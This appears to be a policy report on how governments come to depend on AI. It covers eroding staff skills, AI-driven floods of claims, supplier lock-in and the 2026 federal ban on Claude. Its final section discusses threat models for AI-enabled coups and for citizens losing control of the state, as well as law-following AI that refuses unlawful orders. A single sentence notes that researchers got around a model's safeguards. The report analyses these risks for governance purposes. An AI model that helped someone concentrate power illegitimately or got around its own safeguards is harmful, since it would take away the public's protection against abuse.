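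The damage takes a long time to appear. In an office with 40 qualified reviewers, four might leave each year and four trainees, hired five years earlier, take their places. If the office stops hiring trainees because AI now does their work, it will still have 40 reviewers for about five years, because the trainees it has already hired will keep replacing those who leave.

| Year after the last trainees joined | Qualified reviewers |
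|---|---|
| 5 | 40 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 |

For five years nothing seems to happen, because earlier trainees are still qualifying. If the office notices the decline in year 8 and immediately starts hiring trainees again, they qualify in year 13. By then the office is down to 12 reviewers. It could recruit experienced people from elsewhere, but not if other offices have also stopped hiring trainees.

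Public bodies already have fewer junior staff, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of US federal workers under 35 fell from 18% at the end of 2024 to 16.8% after the 2025 cuts. Only 7.9% of federal employees were under 30 in January 2026, compared with 19.4% of the US labour force, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. The government's personnel office lost both junior staff and the experienced people who could have taught them. GAO found that 41% of its employees under 30 left, and that 57% of everyone who left had at least 11 years of federal service, MeriTalk reports.

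Legal work has the same problem. The lawyers who draft bills for the US House already describe a training bottleneck. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told McQue that replacing entry-level lawyers with AI risks "deteriorating our own legal system".

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls it "capacity dissolution" when an institution keeps producing decisions and reports but gradually loses the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. Yao distinguishes this from deskilling because it can happen even while a few specialists keep their skills and the system works well. For example, a claimant may receive a clear and correct letter but find that no official they can reach is able to explain why the rule is the way it is.

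Part of Yao's argument is that a good policy memo used to show that its author understood the alternatives. If a model can write the memo, the memo no longer shows this, and a department that still judges its staff by their memos will not notice when they stop understanding the alternatives. The argument is conceptual and includes no data, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

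### AI on both sides of the counter

The effort of applying has always limited how many people apply. According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, an AI agent could research, write and submit an appeal against a British council tax band for about 12p. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for surges in demand that AI makes possible and that strain the service.

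A search across 12 countries found 84 cases in which officials or another reputable source attributed a surge to AI. In 87% of them, people used language models to write legal-sounding text and did the rest themselves. The method cannot show that AI caused the surges, and some of them began before ChatGPT existed. The search also probably missed many cases, because it could only find those that someone had noticed and discussed publicly.

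The clearest figures come from courts and tribunals. The German figures below are from Schmitz and colleagues, and the Australian figures are from The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

| Where | What rose | Rise | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some German social courts | Caseload | 55% in 2025 | Courts largely attribute it to AI-written claims |
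| Australia's Fair Work Commission | Workload | An estimated 70% in three years | Commission attributes it partly to AI |
| US federal civil courts | Share of cases filed without a lawyer | From 11.3% to 16.9% | Timing and style fit, cause not proved |

The American row comes from the most thorough study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which covers about 2.8 million cases filed between 2008 and 2025. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was almost flat before ChatGPT's release, then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter studied. We would expect this gradual acceleration if people were slowly learning about a new tool. In a separate analysis, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found almost the same rise in case types where the documents follow a formula. It found no such increase in complex cases, which also fits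 the AI explanation.

The length of submissions can add as much work as their number. Suppose a planning office receives 1,000 objections a month and spends 20 minutes on each. That takes 333 hours, or full-time work for a little over two officials. AI then helps residents send 1,500 objections that take 40 minutes each, so the work triples to 1,000 hours and requires nearly seven officials. If the office buys a tool that cuts reading time to ten minutes per objection, the total drops to 250 hours and two officials can manage again. Without the tool, the office would need about five more officials.

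Governments are already using AI to respond to the surge. Schmitz and colleagues found that in 21 of their 84 cases, the office brought in AI tools for this reason, for example to analyse comments on local plans in the UK. Most of these tools handle a single step. The strain so far has been moderate. In the US courts, cases are not yet taking measurably longer, according to Futurism.

Once the planning office and residents both use AI, neither can easily stop, and each is behaving sensibly by continuing. The office cannot switch its tool off without hiring more staff. A resident who writes half a page by hand has to compete with neighbours whose objections run to thirty pages and cite the relevant policies. If people come to believe that software reads the objections first, they have a reason to write for the software and no longer need to keep their objections short.

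### How real objections get lost

A German social court received letters that ran to more than 4,000 pages. An important fact on page 2,900 of such a letter legally counts as submitted, but an official may never see it. Similarly, tools that sort large numbers of submissions into themes, such as the UK's Consult, may miss a rare but important objection.

Government offices may also stop reading what the public sends them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue he feared that US agencies might begin to ignore comments on proposed rules because they cannot tell which are real, though he had no figures. Authorities in Germany and Japan have already dismissed consultation responses in batches, according to Schmitz and colleagues, and Japanese authorities blocked some by internet address. Such measures work, but they can also exclude a person with a genuine objection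 who used the same template.

Automated reading could also hide deliberate exclusion. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a campaign group, pointed to the ChatGPT review of humanities grants and warned that officials could just as easily tell a model to discard every comment that mentions race or gender. Nobody has shown that an agency has done this. If one did, a commenter would be unlikely to find out, because the only sign would be that the published rule didn't mention their point.

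### The case for easier access

"Flooding" describes the surge from the office's point of view. Many of the new applicants may already have had a good claim but lacked the time, the confidence or a lawyer. Some governments tolerate or deliberately keep difficult procedures because these hold down the number of claims, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps other eligible people to claim, the law is working as written and the budget was too small.

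Evidence from US courts partly supports this reply. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to come from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants do not explain the rise. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes an observer who has seen better pleadings from workers without lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets Shah and Levy's results as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer.

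Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the AI-drafted ones did not win more often. AI may make weak claims look worth filing, or it may draw in people whose claims are sound but who need more than a well-written complaint. About 39% of the AI-drafted complaints were not dismissed, and some of those plaintiffs would probably never have filed without help.

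Fees are the quickest way to reduce the number of requests and claims, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom-of-information requests. But fees deter poor people with good claims more than companies with bad ones. An office that wants to keep access open has to hire people, redesign the service (which can take years), or use more AI.

### How the three processes feed one another

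Under a plan from October 2026, the Dutch government intends to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15%, with the help of AI, and to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, doubts that the government can meet its targets. She noted that earlier Dutch cuts led to more hiring later, and that AI creates new work when people use AI agents to send institutions large numbers of complaints.

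If hiring does not follow this time, a smaller staff will have to deal with the complaints and will pass more of them to software. Juniors will then handle fewer complaints themselves, so fewer juniors will learn to notice when the software has misread one. Mistakes that go unnoticed will lead to more complaints. After some years, a minister who wanted people to do the work again would face a larger caseload, a smaller staff and few people able to train recruits.

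This sequence is not inevitable. US agencies have rehired some of their staff, the IRS had to suspend AI projects it could not support, and governments have used fees and blocks to stop surges. Each of these interrupts the cycle but has drawbacks.

To check whether it is becoming dependent, an office could have its staff decide fifty recent cases without AI every few months. If they matched the speed and quality of work from before AI, and could still handle the current caseload at that speed, dependence would not be forming. The test would have to include junior staff, because experienced staff might keep doing well for years after the office had stopped training anyone to replace them. It would also help to ask the people who signed the original decisions to defend them without looking at the system's explanation.

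## What happens when the supplier raises its price, is banned or goes offline?

An office can lose an AI system if its supplier raises the price, gets into a dispute with the government or has to withdraw the product. All three happened to US federal agencies within about 15 months. They got the leading chatbots almost free in August 2025 and began paying for them based on use in October 2026. Between those dates, the president ordered them to stop using one company's products, and the same company had to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks.

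### Chatbots for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, offered agencies the chatbots through its OneGov programme. GSA (2025) announced a price of $0.47 for Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Claude cost $1, and ProPublica puts Elon Musk's Grok at $0.42. These prices covered a whole agency, although *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the Claude price as $1 per user.

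Both prices were far below normal. Ask Sage, a rival company that filed a formal protest against the deals, put the usual cost of such tools at $20 to $35 per user per month, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025). At those rates, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year.

Software companies that use loss-leader pricing sell at a loss to win customers, hoping to earn the money back from them later. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, analysed the OneGov prices in a March 2026 paper. She argues that a nominal price makes adoption look exciting and low-risk, while the real drawbacks, including a weaker bargaining position, come later. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her conclusion: "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." Federal purchasing rules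 already warn officials about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract.

Her argument depends on switching costs, which limit how much a supplier can overcharge. Suppose 1,000 people in a department use one chatbot every day, and a rival offers an equally good one for $20 per user per month on a two-year contract. Each person would need ten hours to rewrite prompts, copy files and learn the new tool, and staff time costs $60 an hour. Switching would therefore cost $600,000, or $25 per user per month over the two years. The present supplier could charge up to $45 before the department would save money by leaving. If switching took each person only two hours, the limit would be $25. On the first day of the promotion, it would have been close to $20, because nobody yet had any prompts or files to move.

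Tillipman describes the lock-in from the OneGov deals as behavioural, because people get used to a tool and stay with it to avoid the nuisance of switching. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. She thinks the deals may not tie agencies to a product technically, since agencies can usually export their data and buy something else. If an agency withdraws a tool, staff may also keep using it secretly. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

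GSA argues that the deals let agencies try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, and that the government gets better terms when it buys as a single customer. It also says the AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion while giving roughly 3.5 million employees access. That is about $400 per employee, close to the price of a year's subscription cited by Ask Sage ($240 to $420), so GSA probably calculated the savings as the difference between the promotional and list prices. If so, the figure overstates the savings for any agency that would not have bought a subscription for every employee.

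### Paying by use

The offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. A month before, the public terms for Gemini mentioned a per-user price but gave no figure, and those for Claude did not mention renewal. Agencies had spent a year building habits around these products without knowing what they would cost once the offers ended.

OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October and runs for 27 months. Agencies pay for ChatGPT by use, at a 50% discount, with no access fee or minimum order. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, then announced similar terms with a 40% discount, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google kept Gemini at $0.47 until 15 November, and by late October nobody had announced what would follow.

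Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. They count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, so having an AI agent work through a long case file can cost hundreds of times as much as asking a short question.

This makes the bill hard to predict. An agency with 1,000 users pays $30,000 a month at a flat price of $30 per user. If it pays by use instead, 950 occasional users might cost $5 each and 50 people who run agents might cost $400 each, for a total of $24,750. If another 50 people, 5% of the staff, start running agents, the bill rises by 80% to $44,500. The technology analyst firm Forrester warns that a few heavy users can turn a successful adoption into a budgeting problem. Gartner, another such firm, says that suppliers do not make clear how they calculate and bill tokens.

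A private company can absorb an unexpected cost like this more easily than a US agency, which has a fixed annual budget that it generally may not overspend. If heavy use exhausts the money in July, managers have to find more, ration the tool, or switch it off until the new financial year begins in October, which amounts to an outage for staff who rely on it.

Charging by use helps a customer who fears lock-in. With no minimum order, an agency can move a tenth of its work to a rival next week and compare the results without paying for two full sets of subscriptions. The discounts also suggest that agencies kept more bargaining power than Tillipman feared, probably because several companies were competing for them. But large customers often get discounts, and a percentage discount protects the buyer only if the list price doesn't rise. The agencies' total bills for 2027 will be a better test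 of her prediction.

### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, arguing that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations and that a company should not decide what the military may do. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, arguing that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for foreign adversaries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

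For civilian agencies, the order was close to an ideal experiment because it came without warning and had nothing to do with how well Claude did their work. It was also confusing. O'Brien and Toropin report that only the Pentagon had six months to comply, but NASA thought it did too. The Hill's *Nobody really knows* (2026) reports that nearly three weeks after the order, several agencies still had no formal instructions beyond the president's social media post.

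| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | A chatbot for all staff | Cut access within hours; ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available |
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved to rival tools "easily", according to a spokesman |
| State Department | StateChat, its internal chatbot | Switched to an older OpenAI model |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | No clear alternative at first |
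| Office of Personnel Management | An early trial | Stopped, with no effect expected |

HHS had the worst experience. Its AI leaders got less than an hour's notice after the president's post, and thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. An official there told The Hill that people lost their work, and that a gradual phase-out of Claude would only have been annoying. An internal email obtained by FedScoop had promised that the department would preserve users' history. If it did, the work still existed but staff couldn't get to it, which was still a problem for anyone with a report due that week. HHS did not ask its divisions until the following Monday to find out which of their systems relied on Anthropic and what could replace them.

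The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, moved more gradually. Its chatbot, Elsa, already offered both Claude and Gemini, and the agency encouraged staff to start using Gemini before Claude became unavailable. But one employee told NOTUS that the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", because the agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts and they were just starting to use the system. The employee also considered Claude far better than Gemini for scientific reviews and statistical code. The 18-month estimate was one person's forecast, made before the switch, and some of the reviewers' skill in writing prompts must have carried over.

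The State Department had built StateChat to run on several models, and a source there told FedScoop that the ban proved this approach right. The switch was quick, but it left the department with a less current model. StateChat moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). GPT-4.1's answers would not have reflected the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024 unless someone supplied the facts. A diplomat would notice that gap at once, but might miss a smaller one, such as a change of deputy minister. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had to move them by 6 March, a week after the order.

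Treasury's engineers had the easiest task because their code stayed in the department's own files, and a programmer can run it to see whether the new tool has broken anything. The only public evidence that the move went well is a spokesman's statement, made days after the Treasury secretary announced the move. NASA's two chatbots were harder to move because both used one version of Claude, but one was a pilot and the other had not yet launched, so a delay would have harmed few people.

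Some agencies also used Claude without buying it from Anthropic. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had a tool from Andesite AI for investigating cyberattacks, which ran Claude through Amazon's cloud service. FedScoop reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies, and about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The true number is almost certainly higher because many entries do not identify the model. Contractors did not know whether the order covered tools they used in their own offices. Lawyers told The Hill that contractors who had to replace a subcontractor or a tool might pass the cost on to the government. An agency that counts only its own licences will miss its dependence on Claude through other companies' products and through its contractors.

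### The return of civilian use

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, and the GSA put the company's products back on its purchasing schedule (GSA, 2026). The ban had lasted four weeks for most civilian agencies. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

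The other designation rests on a different law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

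The judges on both sides of that decision were discussing a kind of dependence. The majority worried that the military could not carry on if a supplier's product refused a task. This worry is reasonable for any model built into a weapons system, whatever one thinks of the designation, and it applies equally to a model that stops because of a technical fault.

The government also found it hard to do without the company. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House moved back towards Anthropic in the spring because the company's most advanced models were too powerful to ignore. Agencies had begun testing one of them, Mythos, for cybersecurity while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin noted in her August ruling that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic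 after the designation. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and that the Energy Department's top IT official said "everybody wants" it.

HHS went furthest. On 19 October, the department, which had cut off Claude within hours, announced that it would buy Claude without open competition until it could hold a contest among several suppliers. It justified this in its notice by claiming that only Claude could provide "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". This reasoning is circular, because no other product could continue a Claude deployment. Most of the services listed in the notice are ordinary ones, such as chat, drafting and summarising. Tillipman told FedScoop, in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*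 (2026), that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and summed up the department's reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going".

Her second remark fits the facts better than her first. HHS had told its staff in March to use ChatGPT and Gemini, and there is no public evidence that any of its services failed as a result. A department that could do the work with another tool but wants to avoid moving is not dependent by the first section's definition. But the notice is good evidence of a switching cost. After less than a year of use, interrupted by a ban, the department preferred defending an unusual purchase to moving its staff again.

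### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026, Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let it discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from everyone, including Americans. Anthropic presumably could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, since many of them live and work in the United States.

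The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available again, including through cloud services. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of US organisations that the federal government had approved.

The practical damage was probably small, because few offices are likely to have built anything important on models that were a few days old. Six months later, it could have been much worse. The benefit office in the first section, which fell behind by 440 cases a day without its AI, would have built up a backlog of more than 5,000 cases in the 12 working days between 12 and 30 June. If its staff could clear 100 extra cases a day once the AI was back, they would need over ten weeks to catch up.

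### Governments outside the United States

American agencies got Claude back in March, after the ban, because the supplier could sue in an American court. A European ministry whose caseworkers used a US model would have little say in a dispute between the model's maker and the US government. In the June withdrawal, it would have lost the model because of a decision about US national security and needed another such decision to get it back. The terms on which Mythos 5 returned show that foreign customers can also remain excluded after American ones regain access.

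Buying from two suppliers helps when one of them has trouble, but it doesn't protect against all of these risks. If two services are each unavailable for 14 days a year and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about half a day a year (14/365 × 14 days). Having a second supplier is roughly how StateChat kept running through the ban. But a foreign government that buys from both OpenAI and Google would lose both services on the same day if the United States restricted exports of all advanced American models.

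The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further than most to reduce its reliance on US technology. It is replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source programs, which anyone may use and modify without depending on a single company. By October 2025, it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to the new system. The state government expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of about €9 million. Those figures don't include the disruption to staff, who complained of email problems during the move.

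The project is about email and documents, but an office that gives up Word and Outlook also gives up Copilot and has to choose another AI assistant.

The closest equivalent for AI is an open-weight model, which an institution can download and run on its own computers. No foreign government or company can switch that copy off. But the institution needs suitable hardware and people to maintain it, and the model is usually less capable than the best commercial ones. Many offices could reasonably use a better model for daily work and keep an open-weight one in reserve. The reserve only has to be good enough to keep urgent cases moving, and the State Department's staff managed with a model whose knowledge was more than a year out of date.

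### Why a workflow is harder to replace than a chatbot

Someone who uses a chatbot to shorten emails can easily switch to a rival's product. A tailored workflow is harder to switch because it may include instructions tested on one model, connections to the agency's databases, security approvals and staff training. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so staff need to test all the instructions again.

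If a team of scientific reviewers has 40 standard prompts, tests each on 50 old documents and spends 15 minutes checking each answer, moving to a new model takes 500 hours, or about three months for one person. If the team skipped the tests, everything would appear to run as before, but the team would no longer know how often the system is wrong, which is worse than a delay. The HHS official who spoke to The Hill expected that agencies that had built whole systems on Claude would have "a ton of work".

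The evidence from 2026 weakly supports this distinction. The accounts of easy moves come mostly from spokespeople, who had reason to say that the president's order caused no trouble, while the accounts of difficult moves come from anonymous employees who liked the tool they were losing. No agency has published how long its staff took to regain their previous speed, or whether the quality of their work changed. Contracts that secure a right to leave, and regular practice in working without a system, could make such moves easier, as a later section explains.

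American agencies were also lucky that ChatGPT and Gemini were already approved, installed and almost free when they lost Claude, thanks to the same cheap deals that had encouraged staff to rely on chatbots. No agency in these accounts had to go back to working without AI. The ban therefore showed only how much they depended on one supplier. An office that has a single supplier, or has cut staff because of AI, should not expect to cope as easily with a similar order.

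## Could citizens lose control of a state that runs on AI?

A government whose AI works perfectly might no longer need its citizens' work, money or cooperation. That could harm democracy more than losing the AI system, which would leave the government with a backlog. No state runs this way today, but researchers have described two ways it could happen, through a long series of sensible decisions or through a leader who seizes power.

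### What states need from their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens influence the state not only by voting, protesting and answering consultations, but also because the state cannot function without them. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a large army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may protect citizens more than elections do, and that we overlook it because every state so far has needed its people.

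If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the police, the government would no longer need its people for these things and would have less reason to please them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its office asked. Elections would continue, but ministers would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was. Public services might well improve, with less crime and less petty corruption, so few people would see a reason to object.

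| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| States serve people partly because they depend on them | Historical comparisons, especially with oil states |
| AI can replace most of what people do for the state | Rapid progress, but little replacement of officials yet |
| Governments will choose to replace people | Plans in New Zealand and the Netherlands to cut jobs with the help of AI |
| Elections and courts will not make up for the loss | Almost none, because no state has reached this point |

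Oil states are the closest test of the argument. A government funded by oil revenue can do without most taxes and buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. Such governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can withstand this kind of income. Norwegians still pay high taxes, however, so Norway is an imperfect test too.

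Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 goes to wages (roughly the US share) and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects 26, of which workers supply 18, or 69%. Then AI doubles the country's income to 200, while wages fall to 20 and profits rise to 180. The government now collects 42, of which workers supply 6, or 14%. It can spend about 60% more on its people, but it has much less financial reason to do so because little of its revenue now comes from their wages.

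Pensioners seem to count against this argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet many democracies treat them well, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and in no known democracy has almost everyone been in a pensioner's position.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who live on government payments lose their economic leverage over the government while the government gains economic leverage over them. This argument is persuasive if officials can cut off one person's payment at will, but less so if everyone gets the same payment and a court will enforce it.

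The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving for long enough to replace most workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. AI has improved quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but governments have so far cut staff mostly for reasons other than AI, as the figures on US agencies showed.

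### Officials who can say no

In the second route, a leader takes control deliberately. A leader who wants to break the law needs people to write the order, carry it out and keep quiet about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, warns that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person. The warning is about AI more capable than top human experts, including robots that could replace soldiers.

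One of its historical examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order. The refusals did not save the prosecutor, but they showed the whole country that something was wrong. Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned within ten months.

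Forethought also cites soldiers who refused to join coups, whistleblowers, and autocrats who have always needed supporters. But the need for human cooperation is an unreliable protection. By Forethought's own figures, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all with human soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups succeed when everyone else stands aside. Mature democracies have rarely had coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

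Elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland have also dismantled checks on their power while ordinary civil servants were in their posts. So officials can check a leader's power, but mainly where people already expect that check to work.

In the United States, the check is weakening for reasons unrelated to AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how the Supreme Court in June 2026 ended a 90-year-old arrangement that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The administration has also created a class of career officials it can dismiss at will. Both changes make it riskier for officials to refuse an order.

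AI could help a leader abuse power even without giving an unlawful order. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff to enforce them. Suppose a city has 5,000 restaurants and can inspect 500 a year. A mayor who sent the inspectors only to his critics would neglect the rest, and the inspectors would notice. With AI, he could search every restaurant's records, find a real breach at each critic's business, and prosecute only those.

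### Software that refuses

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose one response, which is to design AI agents in government to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when their users tell them not to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which may look law-abiding most of the time but break the law for their user whenever they can get away with it.

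*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, traces the proposal for law-following AI to the law of agency, which assumes that a person acting for someone else must still obey the law themselves. O'Keefe and his co-authors think the case for the proposal is strongest in government, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from being sued afterwards. They would therefore require a government agency to show that an AI follows the law before using it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that this check has to cover cases where someone instructs the AI to break the law.

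An AI model that replaced many officials would probably have to refuse unlawful orders much more reliably than each official did to give the same protection. Suppose an unlawful order passes through 20 officials, each with only a 10% chance of refusing it or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replaced them, the copies would probably all react alike, so the model would have to refuse about 88% of such orders to match the officials.

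A leader can also reword the order. If the model has an independent 88% chance of refusing each version, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is about 72%. Officials copy one another, so the 12% figure overstates how well they resist, but an official who refuses the first version may also warn colleagues about the second. For AI to replace that warning, someone outside the leader's control has to see the refused requests. Forethought recommends keeping logs that several people review and buying critical systems from more than one developer.

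Deciding what the AI should refuse is also hard. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often disagree about the limits on following orders. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open which laws should count, and would let an agent take some legal risks, since one that stopped at every legal doubt would be useless. The AI would probably not refuse to help with the restaurant prosecutions, because each one is lawful on its own. US law forbids the government to punish people for their opinions, as the ruling on the humanities grants confirmed, but a model given one file at a time cannot detect how the mayor chose the files.

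An AI system's refusal to follow an order also protects nobody if the person giving the order can change the system. A president cannot retrain a civil service overnight, but whoever controls an AI system may be able to retrain it that quickly or switch to a more obedient one.

Some of this is already a practical question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, gives top priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. It also tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Belshaw compares Claude's resulting role to a conscientious objector's. The two instructions are compatible as long as Claude only declines to act and does not resist correction. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, points out that the constitution does not apply to the version of Claude that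 Anthropic supplies to the military, where a refusal might matter most.

A law-following system partly addresses the Pentagon's objection to letting a company limit what the military may do, because the limits come from legislatures and courts. But a model can be wrong about the law, so it might still stop in the middle of an operation, as the appeals court feared. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly desirable". Caputo, who makes the best case for using more AI in government, is one of the report's 32 authors.

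### How democracies already control experts

Few citizens or judges understand how their government sets limits on air pollution. In 1887 the US Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways because legislators and courts could not keep up with them. Caputo describes the result as a trap in which a government needs expertise to deal with new technology, but the more expert it becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and voters to follow what it does. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the discussion of one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

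Administrative law lets judges oversee expert agencies through requirements such as public comment and written reasons, which judges can check without technical expertise. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo applies the same methods to delegating decisions about AI to AI systems. People would give the systems limited tasks with clear instructions, require reasons, take public comments, and keep some choices for themselves, such as how much risk is acceptable. He calls the analysis preliminary and says that administrative law will not fit every case.

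These controls have themselves become a burden. When the US government last tightened its standard for fine particles in the air, it took three years to change one number, had to process 700,000 comments, and wrote a 200-page explanation. AI should be compared with human bureaucracy as it actually is, which few people can follow either.

Caputo wants to use AI to make government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand why it made a decision and who is responsible for it. Courts, legislators and citizens could use AI to search a huge record and find the assumptions behind a decision. Agencies that use AI would have to document each system's purpose, its test results, how they monitor it and which version they used. Judges would defer to an agency if it had properly audited its AI, rather than because of its expertise.

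He also proposes that some software updates should count as changes to the law. Suppose a benefit agency uses a model to decide whether an illness is "severe", and tests a new version on 1,000 old files. Each version refuses 200 claims, but the new one approves 80 people whom the old one refused and refuses 80 whom the old one approved. The wording of the regulation hasn't changed, yet 160 people get a different answer, and an agency that looked only at the refusal rate would miss this. Under Caputo's proposal, an update that amounts to amending the rule would need a public procedure, as a change to the wording does.

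Caputo says most of this could work with existing systems, given testing for each use, monitoring and legal safeguards. Those conditions are hard to meet, since most of the high-impact AI uses the US government has deployed already lack some of the required risk information. If courts deferred to audits, agencies would also have a reason to choose lenient auditors, so a court would have to look at who did the audit and what they were allowed to see.

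### Whether outsiders can inspect AI reasoning

Caputo argues that AI may be easier to examine than an official, and in one respect he is clearly right. An auditor can give a model the same 1,000 files twice, changing only the claimants' nationality, and count how many answers change. Nobody can do this with an official, who remembers the first file and knows that someone is watching. An auditor could have used this test to find the nationality factor in the Dutch childcare model without reading its code. The test works only if the agency has kept the exact version of the model it used.

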